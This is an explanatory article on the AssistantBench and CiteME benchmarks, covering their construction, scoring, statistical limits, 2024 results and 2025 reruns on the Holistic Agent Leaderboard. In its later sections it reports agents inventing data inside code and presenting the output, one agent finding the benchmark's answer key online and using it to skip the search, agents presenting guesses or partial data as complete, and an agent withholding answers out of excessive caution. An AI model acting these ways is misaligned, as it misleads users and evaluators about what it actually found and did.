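# AssistantBench and CiteME: Ofir Press's 2024 tests of web agents and citation finding

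## Ofir Press, his co-authors and their rules for a hard benchmark

AssistantBench and CiteME are benchmarks from 2024, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers that researchers use to score and compare AI systems. AssistantBench has 214 questions that a person could answer with several minutes of web browsing. CiteME has 130 passages from machine learning papers, each missing one citation, and the system has to name the cited paper. Researchers call this task citation attribution.

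AssistantBench and CiteME together cover much of what people want from a research assistant, which is to look something up and return with the right answer. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, did badly on both in 2024. Models have changed a great deal since, so those scores describe only the systems of that year. Ofir Press, who has argued for years about how to build a good benchmark, is an author of both benchmarks.

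### The authors

In 2024 Press was a postdoctoral researcher at Princeton University. He is best known for co-authoring SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues from popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, and SWE-agent, a system for solving them. According to his website, SWE-agent was the first open-source agent to pass 10% on SWE-bench. He has since left Princeton, and *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), another benchmark he co-authored, lists him at Meta FAIR, an AI research laboratory of Meta.

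Ofir Press is fifth of six authors on *AssistantBench* (Yoran, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024). Ori Yoran of Tel Aviv University is first, and Jonathan Berant, also of Tel Aviv, with whom Press had worked as a student there, is last. On CiteME, also from 2024, Press's brother Ori shares first authorship with Andreas Hochlehnert; both were at the Tübingen AI Center in Germany. Ofir Press shares last authorship with Matthias Bethge of Tübingen, a position that in this field usually goes to senior researchers.

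So "Press's benchmarks" is shorthand, though both draw on his earlier work. Some of the AssistantBench baselines use self-ask prompting, a method from his doctoral years in which a model writes and answers smaller questions before giving a final answer. *CiteME* (Ori Press, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2024) models the instructions for its own system on those of SWE-agent.

### Three ways to look for a fitness class

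Yoran and colleagues give the example of a visitor to New York who wants an early-morning fitness class near a particular park.

A closed-book model is a language model that answers from memory, without search or other tools. Its training text may well include the names of New York gyms but is much less likely to include their current timetables. The model can easily name a real gym and give a made-up time.

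A retrieval-augmented model reads search results before it answers but cannot operate web pages. It might find a list of gyms in the neighbourhood, and perhaps a review that mentions morning classes, but it cannot retrieve a timetable that appears only after someone clicks on a date.

An agent is a language model run in a loop, choosing actions such as searching or clicking and receiving their results. It can open a map, note the gyms around the park and read the schedule on each gym's website, roughly as a person would. The prompts, tools and control code that turn a model into an agent are called its scaffold. A score on an agent task depends on both the model and the scaffold, so a better scaffold can raise the score without any change to the model.

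A closed-book model that names the missing paper in CiteME is relying on memorization, which means answering from text seen in training instead of doing the task. Because CiteME is supposed to measure searching, a memorized answer is a false positive.

### Low scores at launch

Press set out his views in an essay, *How to Build Good Benchmarks*. The advice that caught on was that scores should be as low as possible when a benchmark comes out. A benchmark builder who writes as shash42 quotes the essay in a post, *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, as an example of what people in the field often hear.

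There is an obvious practical case for the advice. A benchmark on which the best model already scores 85% has little room left to register progress. The AI researcher Jason Wei makes a similar point from the other end: Wei, in *Successful language model evals*, recalls that models saturated GLUE and SuperGLUE, two tests of language understanding, so quickly that people stopped using them. (A benchmark is saturated when scores are so near the top that it no longer separates one good model from another.)

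Press's further reason concerns memorization. SWE-bench and ProgramBench both draw on public code, and critics object that models have trained on the answers. Press (2026) replied in a post that scores start near 0%, which shows that the models have not memorized the answers. This is a good argument when a benchmark launches, but it does not cover a model trained a year later, which may have read the benchmark and other people's solutions to it. SWE-bench had this problem. In February 2026 OpenAI gave flawed tests and training leakage as its reasons for dropping SWE-bench Verified, the cleaned-up version it had released in 2024 (*Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, 2026). By 1 September the top score on that version was 97%, and the testing company Vals AI had stopped running new models on it.

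In practice, the teams followed two more rules. The first is that tasks should come from real life. Yoran and colleagues asked people for searches they had recently needed to do, and CiteME takes its passages from published papers. The second is that a program should be able to check the answer. AssistantBench includes only tasks with a closed-form answer that is unlikely to change quickly, and each answer in CiteME is the title of one paper.

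These two rules conflict because much of what people ask of an assistant has no definite answer, such as which of three daycare centres would suit a child, or whether a cited paper supports the sentence that cites it. shash42 writes that benchmarks in general contain tasks that are easy to collect and quick to verify, and that these often cover only a small part of the ability the benchmark is named after. shash42 considers this a reasonable compromise if the name doesn't overstate what the benchmark tests.

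The best system in the AssistantBench paper scored about 26 points out of 100, and the best on CiteME got 35.3% right. Those scores are low, as the advice recommends, but well above zero. Scores were much lower on ProgramBench, which asks agents to rebuild whole programs without seeing the source code. At its launch in May 2026, none of nine models fully solved any of the 200 tasks. Because all-zero scores cannot rank models, Yang and colleagues added a softer measure, the share of tasks on which a model passed at least 95% of the tests. The best model reached 3% on that measure. In an interview with Yang published by Snorkel AI, the host says that a GPT model scored above zero the week after release.

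In *How to Create a Benchmark*, Steunebrink (2026) gives a slightly different rule, that tasks should "sit inside the frontier difficulty band". If this means that tasks can be too hard as well as too easy, AssistantBench and CiteME had a more suitable difficulty in 2024 than a benchmark on which every system fails.

### What happens to the items a model already solves

In a post, shash42 argues that low launch scores are the wrong goal. Once a benchmark succeeds, people optimize for it and find the easiest way to raise the score, which often doesn't require the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. One example is MMMU Pro, a test of whether models understand images, on which a system could answer at least half the questions without the image. A launch score doesn't reveal such shortcuts, because the models available at the time may not yet exploit them. shash42 recommends that builders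 first attack their own benchmark, using training, better prompts or a coding agent set to look for loopholes, and minimize the score these attacks can reach.

The most specific complaint is about filtering. Running a strong model on all the candidate items and discarding whatever it solves is a quick way to get a low launch score. If the model has a 70% chance of solving each of 100 candidates, it misses about 30. Those 30 become the benchmark, so the model scores 0%. A second model that is equally good but makes independent errors also has a 70% chance on each item, so it solves about 21 of the 30 and scores 70%. The published scores rise from 0% to 70% even though the second model is no better than the first.

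This result depends on the models' errors being independent, as shash42 acknowledges. In practice models make correlated errors, and many of the 70 discarded items may have been easier for any model built along current lines. Some of the effect remains when errors are partly correlated. Suppose that 20 of the 100 candidates are beyond every current model and that each model has a 7-in-8 chance on each of the other 80. The first model still averages 70%, and its 30 misses are the 20 impossible items plus 10 that it got wrong by bad luck. An equally good second model will solve about 9 of those 10, for a score of 29% on the filtered set. That is much less than the 70% it would average if errors were independent, but it still looks like a 29-point improvement over the first model.

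CiteME is open to this complaint because its builders removed the items that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, could answer from memory. GPT-4o therefore scored 0% on the remaining items when it had no tools. Also without tools, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored 15.1%, and GPT-4o scored 7.6% when the prompt included a worked example. Neither model could search in these tests, so the higher scores don't reflect progress at finding papers.

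The filter still seems to have done limited damage. shash42 argues that people who filter a benchmark should understand what makes the kept items harder than the discarded ones, and ask whether that difference is the ability they meant to measure. CiteME does fairly well by this standard. Its filter used a closed-book model, so it mostly removed papers that GPT-4o had memorized, and a test of searching is better without them. Filtering with a search agent would have been much worse, because it would have removed questions the agent had answered by searching. For AssistantBench, Yoran and colleagues labelled tasks by how well closed-book models did on them, so later researchers can concentrate on the harder tasks, as they could with a filter, but still use the full set.

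shash42 also disagrees with Press less than it first appears. shash42 doesn't object to hard benchmarks and calls the essay "ahead of its time" for pointing out what optimization does to a benchmark. Readers seem to have overlooked that advice, which is in a section of bonus guidelines, and focused on the line about low scores.

### Are 130 items enough?

Both benchmarks are small for machine learning, where test sets often have thousands of items. This is partly because of the labour needed to make them. Yoran and colleagues report that their participants struggled to think of varied tasks and gave no more than a handful each, and two of the authors then checked every task by hand.

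Ori Press and colleagues defend CiteME's small size. They note that HumanEval, a set of programming problems on which nearly every major language model paper reported results at the time, has 164 items, and that Bamboogle, a set of questions that take several steps of reasoning, has 125. They also cite research that cut large benchmarks to around 100 items without making them less useful, and add that a small set is cheaper to run and uses less energy.

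The precedents support small benchmarks less than they seem to. HumanEval's wide use shows that it is convenient, not that it is precise. Bamboogle comes from Ofir Press's own doctoral work, so it is hardly independent support. Researchers can compare each shrunken benchmark with the large set it came from, but a benchmark that starts with 130 items has no larger set for comparison.

If a system gets a share p of n items right, and the items are a random sample of the tasks one cares about, the standard error of its score is √(p(1−p)/n). With 100 items and a score of 50%, this is √(0.5 × 0.5/100) = 0.05, or 5 points. About 95% of the time, the score will fall within two standard errors of what the system would get on an unlimited number of similar items.

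| Items | Example | Standard error at a score of 50% | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | AssistantBench development set | 8.7 points | ±17 points |
| 125 | Bamboogle | 4.5 points | ±9 points |
| 130 | CiteME | 4.4 points | ±9 points |
| 164 | HumanEval | 3.9 points | ±8 points |
| 181 | AssistantBench test set | 3.7 points | ±7 points |
| 1,000 | the minimum that Wei recommends | 1.6 points | ±3 points |

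(The development set holds the tasks whose answers are public, for experiments. The answers to the test set stay hidden, for scoring. AssistantBench also gives partial credit, and in that case the formula yields an upper limit, since scores spread out most when every answer is either fully right or fully wrong.)

The best agent on CiteME scored 35.3% and the best closed-book model scored 18.5%. That gap is about three standard errors even if the two scores are treated as separate samples, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. Smaller gaps are less certain. When two systems take the same n items, only the items that exactly one of them solves can separate them. If those items make up a share d of the total, the standard error of a small gap is roughly √(d/n). With d at 20% and 130 items, that is 3.9 points. A lead of 4 or 5 points on CiteME is therefore weak evidence that one model is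 better than another, and leaderboard rankings based on such leads partly reflect luck. Steunebrink counts missing statistical tests among the frequent flaws of agent benchmarks.

The formula is probably too favorable to AssistantBench because it assumes that the tasks are independent. Crowdworkers wrote 102 of the 214 tasks by varying earlier ones, for instance by putting a different actor into a question about films. A system that can handle one such question has a better than average chance of handling its variants, so the benchmark holds somewhat less information than 214 unrelated tasks would.

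## AssistantBench: the tasks, the scoring and the 2024 results

Earlier benchmarks for web agents mostly kept the agent on a single website or inside a simulated copy of the web. In a typical task from one of them, WebVoyager, the agent starts on Amazon and has to find a green Xbox controller rated above four stars. Yoran and colleagues wanted to test agents on the whole web, where finding the right website is part of the task. They accepted a task only if it was likely to meet a real human need, took a person at least several minutes, and had a stable answer that a program could check.

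### Where the 214 tasks came from

The team first surveyed 20 people it knew, asking for time-consuming searches they had recently done, and received 128 tasks. It rejected 56 of them. Some had answers that depended on the day, such as finding the cheapest ticket for *The Lion King* in New York tonight, and others had too many right answers. The remaining 72 came from 18 people, and some needed editing before a program could mark them. For example, one person had asked for the nearest outlet centre with as many as possible of four clothing brands, and the team changed the question to which outlets in Ontario have all four.

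Two crowdworkers, the best of five who tried out, used these seed tasks as templates and wrote 102 more. Each new task took them 20 to 30 minutes and paid $7. The team also recruited 35 experts through Prolific, a site that supplies paid study participants, to write tasks for specialist work. The experts named websites they used in their jobs, the researchers dropped any that required a login or involved very little interaction, and the experts wrote tasks for the rest. Two of the seed tasks also needed expert knowledge, so the team moved them to the expert set, which has 42 tasks from more than 15 fields.

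| Source | Development set | Test set | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| General seed tasks | 12 | 58 | 70 |
| Crowdworkers' variants | 21 | 81 | 102 |
| Experts' tasks | 0 | 42 | 42 |
| All | 33 | 181 | 214 |

The answers to AssistantBench's tasks are spread over 525 pages on 258 websites. For each task, Yoran and colleagues collected the answer, the URLs of pages that confirm it and an explanation of how to find it. They published all three for the development set. To get a test score, developers have to submit predictions to the benchmark's online leaderboard.

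The crowdworkers' tasks are "realistic" only in the sense that they resemble questions people have had. Nobody needed the answers to these particular ones. The other 112 tasks can more fairly be said to come from real life.

### The price of an apartment in Mission Bay

One task is to find the highest price anyone paid for a high-rise apartment in San Francisco's Mission Bay neighbourhood in 2021. A person might open a property site, restrict the map to Mission Bay, filter for apartments sold in 2021 and sort them by price. The top result may be in a low building, so the person would have to open listings one by one until they found one in a high-rise. These steps are easy but slow, and an ordinary search engine is unlikely to return the answer directly.

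Yoran and colleagues describe how a retrieval-augmented model handled a similar task from the development set, which asks for the lowest price of a single-family house sold in Queen Anne, Seattle, in January 2023. The model searched for almost exactly those words and got back a market summary from April 2024, with a median sale price of $1.0 million. That figure is for the wrong year and is a median, not a minimum, so it doesn't answer the question.

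The correct answer is $1,010,000. A model that simply repeated the median would therefore have scored 0.996 out of 1.

### Partial credit

That near-perfect score follows from the rule for numbers. If A is the reference answer and A′ the system's answer, the score is

max{0, 1 − log₁₀(larger of A and A′ / smaller of A and A′)}.

An exact answer has a ratio of 1 and scores 1, because log₁₀(1) = 0. An answer that is double or half the right one has a ratio of 2 and scores about 0.70, because log₁₀(2) is about 0.30. The score reaches zero when the answer is wrong by a factor of ten.

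| Answer wrong by a factor of | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 (exact) | 1.00 |
| 1.1 | 0.96 |
| 1.5 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.30 |
| 10 or more | 0 |

Yoran and colleagues adapted this rule from a benchmark of Fermi problems, which require rough estimates of quantities such as how much coffee people drank at a conference. The rule suits those problems, where getting the order of magnitude right is an achievement, but it is much too generous for house prices. On the Queen Anne task, any guess between about $320,000 and $3.2 million earns at least half a point, and someone who knew only that the house was in Seattle could guess within that range.

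Text answers are scored by the F1 measure of word overlap, which is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both answers. In one development task, the reference answer is "Potash Markets - Clark Street", a supermarket in Chicago. The answer "Potash Markets" shares two words with it, so it scores 2 × 2 / (2 + 4) = 0.67. That seems fair for naming the right shop without the branch. But wr答案 that share words with the reference also get credit. Another task asks for the highest-rated Daniel Craig film that meets certain conditions, and the answer is *Glass Onion: A Knives Out Mystery*. A system that named *Knives Out*, an earlier film, would get about half a point.

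When an answer has several parts, the task specifies a label, called a key, for each. For instance, a question about posting a DVD from Connecticut to Colombia has the keys "sender" and "price (usd)", and the correct values are USPS and 41.75. The scorer compares the values under each key, using the text rule or the number rule. An answer of USPS and $83.50 would get 1 for the sender and 0.70 for the price, an average of 0.85. The scorer also penalizes missing and extra keys. An answer with only the correct sender would average 1 over the keys supplied but 0.5 over the keys in the reference, which gives an F1 score of 0.67.

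Exact match ignores partial credit. In the code of the AssistantBench leaderboard, it is the share of tasks with a score of exactly 1.

Accuracy and exact match can differ widely. In a side experiment, Yoran and colleagues tested their systems on 31 questions from FanOutQA, a benchmark whose answers are all on Wikipedia. They had removed questions that a closed-book model could answer well, so that model's exact match on the remaining 31 was zero by design. It still had the highest accuracy of any system, 40.9 points. The team's own web agent scored 30.0, although it got three questions completely right.

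### SeeAct and SPA

Yoran and colleagues tested two web agents. One was SeeAct, which other researchers had published earlier in 2024. At each step, SeeAct gives the model a screenshot of the page, and the model describes what to do next, such as clicking the "Sold" filter. A second call to the model turns this description into an action by choosing from a list of the buttons, links and boxes on the page. This second step is called grounding.

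SeeAct has no good way to keep track of a long search. The team's agent, SPA (short for SeePlanAct), adds a plan that the model can revise at every step and a memory buffer of notes passed on to later steps. On the Mission Bay task, the buffer could hold the highest price so far while the agent opened the next listing. Both additions are just instructions in the prompt and require no extra training. SPA can also go back to the previous page, jump to a web address and send a query straight to Google.

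Each agent had at most 30 steps per task. SeeAct doesn't produce final answers, so the researchers read the model's written reasoning and extracted an answer by hand when there was one.

### Scores on the test set

The table gives the main results with OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo on the 181 test tasks. "With example" means the prompt included one worked question. Two of the systems combine an agent with a closed-book model, which answers whenever the agent doesn't.

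| System | Answer rate (%) | Precision | Accuracy | Exact match (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 53.6 | 30.7 | 16.5 | 6.1 |
| Closed-book, with example | 89.5 | 24.8 | 22.2 | 8.3 |
| Retrieval-augmented | 60.2 | 19.5 | 11.8 | 5.5 |
| Retrieval-augmented, with example | 48.1 | 22.4 | 10.7 | 3.9 |
| SeeAct | 15.5 | 26.3 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| SPA | 35.9 | 30.9 | 11.1 | 5.5 |
| SeeAct, then closed-book | 89.5 | 26.1 | 23.4 | 9.4 |
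| SPA, then closed-book | 91.7 | 27.5 | 25.2 | 9.9 |

The closed-book model, which had no web access, scored twice as high as SPA, an agent that could browse the web, mostly because it answered more tasks. An unanswered task counts as zero, so accuracy equals the answer rate times precision. That is 0.359 × 30.9 = 11.1 for SPA and 0.895 × 24.8 = 22.2 for the closed-book model with an example. SPA's answers were better on average, but it gave only 65 of them, against 162 for the closed-book model.

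If SPA had answered as often as the closed-book model and kept its precision, it would have scored 27.7. That estimate is probably too high, since the tasks it got lost on may well have been harder than those it finished.

The closed-book model gained from guessing. A wrong answer and a blank one both score zero, so a guess can't lower accuracy, and with partial credit it often raises it. The worked example, which shows a model stating the Instagram follower counts of David and Victoria Beckham without looking them up, seems to have encouraged guessing. With the example in the prompt, GPT-4-Turbo left far fewer tasks blank, and its precision fell by 6 points. Someone choosing an assistant might prefer the version that leaves a task blank rather than guessing, but that version has lower accuracy.

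More than half of the top score of 25.2 also came from guesses by a model that couldn't browse the web. SPA's own answers contributed 11.1 points, and the closed-book model contributed the other 14.1 on tasks where SPA had failed to answer. The combination beat the closed-book model alone by 3 points, which is too little on a test set this small to rule out luck.

The combined system's accuracy was 25.2, but its exact match was 9.9%, or 18 of the 181 tasks. The other 15.3 points came from answers that were partly right or close. Such answers can be useful, since a list with three of four suitable restaurants would still help someone looking for dinner. But the accuracy figure also includes lucky guesses at a price, and a reader can't tell how much each kind of answer contributes.

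With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, the same combination reached an accuracy of 26.4, the highest of any system on the test set. Its lead over closed-book answering was clearer here, especially in exact match, where it scored 13.8% against 6.6% for the closed-book model with an example. SPA alone had a lower accuracy than the closed-book model, 12.9 against 21.9, but got more tasks completely right, 16 against 12. Which of the two ranks higher therefore depends on the measure, though a difference of four tasks is weak evidence for a ranking.

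### Harder and easier tasks

Yoran and colleagues labeled each task easy, medium or hard based on how GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored on it without tools. A task is easy if both models scored at least 0.5, medium if only one did, and hard if neither did. Most tasks are hard, and SPA clearly outperformed SeeAct on the medium and hard ones. However, a numerical answer scores at least 0.5 if it is within a factor of about 3.2 of the correct one, so on some "easy" tasks both models may have made a reasonable estimate without knowing the answer.

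SPA had its lowest score on the experts' tasks, with 7.6 points against 12.9 on the seed tasks, but SeeAct had its highest, with 9.7 against 2.9. Yoran and colleagues suggest that SeeAct benefited because 70% of the expert answers are on a single page, compared with 20% in the rest of the benchmark. SeeAct has no memory buffer, which matters less when a task needs only one page. This is only a plausible guess, because there were just 42 expert tasks and SeeAct answered about ten of them.

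Scores on the development set were similar overall, though some differed more. SPA with the closed-book fallback scored 29.3, the closed-book model with an example scored 23.7, and SPA alone scored 12.7. SeeAct answered one of the 33 tasks, got it wrong and scored zero. These figures are the right comparison for later experiments that use only the public tasks, although the development set is a slightly different test because it has no expert questions.

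### How the systems failed

The researchers reviewed the development-set failures by hand. SeeAct had 33 and SPA had 30, so each failure accounts for about 3 percentage points in the table below.

| Cause of failure | SeeAct | SPA |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation: the agent took a route that would not reach the answer | 63.6% | 36.7% |
| Grounding: it could not operate the page, or missed something on it | 18.2% | 23.3% |
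| Technical fault, such as a failed screenshot | 9.1% | 16.7% |
| It saw the answer but did not give it | 6.1% | 3.3% |
| It gave a wrong answer | 3.0% | 20.0% |

SPA's planning and extra actions seem to have helped with navigation, where failures fell from 21 to 11. It still got stuck sometimes, and in one run it scrolled up and down the same page in a loop. Because it finished more often, it also had more chances to be wrong, and wrong answers rose from one to six. Problems with operating the browser (grounding and technical faults) caused 12 of SPA's 30 failures, and these have little to do with whether the model understood the question.

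Accuracy on the test set peaked at around ten steps and was close to zero for runs of fewer than five or more than fifteen. Agents that get lost keep going, so long runs include many that had already failed, and their low accuracy doesn't show that fifteen steps are too many for every task. The result does suggest that the 30-step limit wasn't what kept accuracy low.

The other systems failed for different reasons. Closed-book models made up facts in 85% of their wrong answers and relied on outdated facts in the rest. One model, asked how much a family would save with annual passes to Seattle Children's Museum, invented the ticket and pass prices and based its answer on them. In 80% of their errors, retrieval-augmented models didn't find the right information. Half of those searches returned irrelevant text. In another 38.5%, the answer required a website tool, such as a map for measuring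 distances, that these models couldn't use.

The team also tested ChatGPT on the development tasks, with web search and code execution switched on, and it got more than 90% of them wrong. Usually it relied on search results that didn't contain the answer. In about 15% of cases it wrote a program, put made-up data into it and presented the output to the user, who could not see the code directly.

Web agents were also expensive, at about $2 per task, compared with 5 to 7 cents for a retrieval-augmented answer and less than one cent for a closed-book answer. One pass over the test set with a web agent comes to nearly $400. Because of this cost, Yoran and colleagues ran each system only once, so their results don't show how much a system's score would vary between runs.

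### Answers that go out of date

Yoran and colleagues added dates to many questions because answers on the live web can change. They estimate that 43.5% of the tasks have answers that will never change. Another 15.4% have answers that could change but are very unlikely to within a few years, such as which park with a playground is closest to a certain museum. The remaining 41.1%, or about 88 tasks, have answers that were unlikely to change within a year but could change later, such as opening hours and gym timetables.

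Some tasks seem to have less stable answers. The answer to the Daniel Craig question must be a film available on Netflix in the United States, but the question doesn't specify a date. A closed-book model answered *Casino Royale*, which the researchers marked as outdated because Netflix no longer had it. The reference answer could go out of date in the same way, and a system that correctly checked the current catalogue would then lose the point.

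The team left out questions whose answers change from day to day, such as whether any Billy Joel concert this year still has tickets under $100 with an unrestricted view, because they can't be scored against a fixed answer key. These are also among the questions people would most want an agent to answer, since no model can have memorized the answers. Yoran and colleagues suggest including them in later versions by having another model judge each answer without a reference.

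## AssistantBench run again with later models

In 2025 researchers at Princeton University ran AssistantBench again as part of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project that tests many models on many agent benchmarks with the same software. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 agent runs on nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000 in total. The researchers knew of no earlier AssistantBench score for any of the models they chose.

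All the AssistantBench runs used one scaffold, Browser-Use, an open-source library that lets a model control a web browser. Each agent had at most 20 steps per task, compared with 30 in 2024. Kapoor and colleagues ran only the 33 public tasks, which make up the development set. This let them score the runs themselves, but it also meant an agent could come across the answer key while searching the web.

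### Fifteen runs on 33 tasks

The paper covers 12 runs, and the team later added three more to HAL's AssistantBench leaderboard. "Low", "medium" and "high" refer to how much reasoning the model does before it acts. The Claude models without a label ran with extended reasoning switched off.

| Model | Accuracy | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| o3, medium | 38.8 | $15 |
| GPT-5, medium | 35.2 | $42 |
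| o4-mini, low | 28.1 | $9 |
| o4-mini, high | 23.8 | $16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.4 | $14 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.7 | $56 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, high | 13.8 | $780 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, high | 13.1 | $16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, high | 11.8 | $99 |
| DeepSeek R1 (May 2025) | 8.8 | $18 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 7.3 | $385 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.1 | $76 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.6 | $2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2.0 | $13 |
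| DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | 0.0 | $5 |

Claude Opus 4.1 with high reasoning cost about 51 times as much as OpenAI's o3 but scored 25 points lower. The exact costs are doubtful because they ignore the discounts that providers give for repeated text. In October 2026 the HAL team also found that its software had counted some model calls twice, which doubled the reported cost for the affected models. The HAL team's notice about this is on Princeton University's *Online Mind2Web* page, which covers another web benchmark in HAL, but the AssistantBench costs may have the same fault.

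The gaps at the top of the table are too small to rank the models reliably. o3 leads GPT-5 by 3.6 points, slightly more than one task, while a score near 39% on 33 tasks has a standard error of up to about 8.5 points. Even when two models take the same tasks, the standard error of the gap would be about 8 points if their results differed on a fifth of them. Kapoor and colleagues ran most configurations only once because repeating them would have cost too much, so nobody knows how much o3's score would change on a second run.

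The two models may also rank differently on precision. In a September 2025 post displayed on Princeton University's HAL site, Peter Kirgis, one of the paper's authors, noted that GPT-5 had higher precision on AssistantBench than o3 and guessed less.

The effect of reasoning is just as uncertain. With more reasoning, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 scored higher, while o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored lower, each by 3.6 to 6.5 points. But the 31.5-point gap between o3 and Opus 4.1 without reasoning is more than three standard errors, so luck is a poor explanation for it.

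### Comparing the runs with 2024

The difference between o3's 38.8 and 26.4, the best test-set score in the original paper, does not measure a year's progress, because the two scores come from different tasks and only the test set includes the experts' questions.

The 2024 scores on the development set are a better comparison, and the later models did surprisingly badly against them. GPT-4-Turbo, working closed-book with a worked example, scored 23.7 on these 33 tasks. Eleven of HAL's 15 runs scored lower, although all of them had a web browser. Seven scored lower than SPA, the 2024 web agent, which got 12.7 without its closed-book fallback. Only o3 and GPT-5 beat the best 2024 combination, which scored 29.3.

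Even this comparison is imperfect, because the scaffold and the step limit changed and some reference answers may have gone out of date by 2025. But outdated answers affect every model that looks them up, so they can't explain why Opus 4.1 did so much worse than o3. The records of what the agents did are more helpful for explaining that gap.

### What the agents' logs contain

Kapoor and colleagues searched the logs with Docent, a tool that uses a language model, in this case GPT-5, to read each transcript and flag certain kinds of behaviour. The 1,634 transcripts came from AssistantBench and two benchmarks of scientific programming, SciCode and CORE-Bench.

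People checked 49 runs flagged with one AssistantBench label, which marks answers not fully supported by what the agent retrieved, and agreed with 87% of the flags. They didn't estimate how many cases the tool had missed. The other AssistantBench labels had no such check, so their figures are less certain.

When agents answered a task, they succeeded (scored at least 0.75) 77% of the time if they had confirmed a result with a second source, and 55% of the time if they hadn't. The checking may not have caused the difference, since easier questions are also easier to check. Both figures are high for agents with such low overall scores.

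The agents must have left most tasks unanswered, which largely explains HAL's low scores. If at least 55% of answers scored at least 0.75, the average answer scored at least 0.41. The 12 runs in the paper had an average accuracy of about 0.17, so the agents could have answered at most about 42% of the tasks.

### Leaked answers and guesses, which can raise scores

In eight runs, an agent found the reference answer online, either in a paper or in a copy of the dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Twelve models each attempted 33 tasks, so this happened in about 2% of the 396 runs. Even if every leak had turned a zero into full marks, the average score would have risen by only 2 points, though a single model could have gained more.

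The paper's abstract describes agents searching for the benchmark instead of solving the task, but the published examples look more innocent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran an ordinary Google search for files about the dog genome, landed on a page of benchmark data, recognized it and went on looking elsewhere. Another task was to find the restaurant open at 11pm on Wednesdays that was closest to a Connecticut park. The model found the question and its answer, "McDonald's", in the dataset, noted that the data seemed to be for testing AI systems, and planned a search to confirm the answer. The second case is harder to excuse, because knowing which restaurant to check let the model skip most of the work.

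Guessing probably raised scores more than the leaks did. Agents had not retrieved full support for 45% of the successful answers. Some of these answers were presumably sound with one detail unchecked, but others were guesses. Kapoor and colleagues write that some agents gained accuracy by guessing from common patterns instead of doing the required search. For example, o4-mini gave a figure from "external knowledge" when a review site blocked it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet needed ten years of snowfall data but found data for only some of those years, and it presented its result as if it covered all ten.

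Partial credit helped too: a number that was too high by three-quarters still passed the audit's threshold for success.

### Withheld answers and crashes, which lower scores

AssistantBench tasks include an instruction not to guess, which some models followed very literally. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes found the information it needed but left the answer blank because of uncertainty over whether the evidence was sufficient. This caution lowered its accuracy. Kapoor and colleagues argue that an instruction like this belongs in the scaffold, not the task.

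The scaffold also gave agents conflicting instructions about how to decline. AssistantBench requires an empty answer when the agent can't find the information, while Browser-Use requires a written answer and a marker that the task failed. In one task, Claude Opus 4 had to find the smallest house sold in Prince Edward Island over a certain period. It reached its last step without an answer because a property site had blocked it as a bot. It set the failure marker and explained what was missing, and the scorer counted the explanation as an attempted answer.

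Kapoor and colleagues write that such cases reduced both accuracy and precision. Precision fell because tasks that should have counted as unanswered were counted as wrong answers. It is less clear why accuracy would fall, since a blank would also have scored zero.

Crashed browsers and similar barriers seem to have hurt results the most. They appeared in roughly 40% of failed tasks across the three benchmarks and in 56% on AssistantBench. The AssistantBench label is indirect. It marks a run that ended without an answer even though the agent had neither used up its steps nor kept repeating the same failed action. Kapoor and colleagues take this as a sign that the browser or scaffold crashed. They can't tell how many of these tasks the agents would otherwise have solved, because an agent that gets past a crash may still fail at the next step.

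### A leaderboard without 2026 models

According to Princeton University's *HAL* website, the team has stopped adding new models while it works on measuring how reliable agents are. In mid-November 2026, o3, GPT-5 and o4-mini, all from 2025, still had the three best AssistantBench results. The newest model on the AssistantBench leaderboard is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025.

HAL's other results suggest that its AssistantBench scores were poor estimates of what even the 2025 models could do. Sonnet 4.5 scored 7.1 on AssistantBench but 74.5% on GAIA, a set of assistant questions that also require web browsing. That was the best GAIA result of any model, though Sonnet 4.5 used a different scaffold there. On Online Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on live websites, Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat o3 by 38.3% to 29.0% with the same Browser-Use scaffold, whereas o3 won by 22 points on AssistantBench.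 Claude 3.7 Sonnet could evidently operate web pages through Browser-Use, so its low AssistantBench score probably had more to do with when it chose to answer.

Scores also depend heavily on the scaffold. On Online Mind2Web, GPT-5 scored 42.3% with SeeAct, the agent from the 2024 AssistantBench experiments, and 32.0% with Browser-Use. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better with Browser-Use, scoring 38.3% compared with 28.3% with SeeAct. HAL tried only one scaffold on AssistantBench, and the models might have ranked differently with another.

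CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers, is a more extreme case. Claude Opus 4.1 had the best score with the benchmark's own scaffold, 51.1%. The newer Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% with Anthropic's Claude Code as its scaffold, and 95.5% after people corrected grading errors. The HAL team says the new scaffold drastically outperformed the old one and now considers the benchmark solved.

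### Browsing the open web in late 2026

Recent models have been scored on other tests of web research, especially BrowseComp, which asks questions whose answers are hard to find online. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement in September 2026 listed scores of 91.5% for that model, 90.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 87.4% for Claude Fable 5. Systems that divide the work among several agents can do slightly better. Claude Mythos 5 scored 88.0% alone and 93.3% in a multi-agent version, according to Anthropic figures collected by R&D World (2026).

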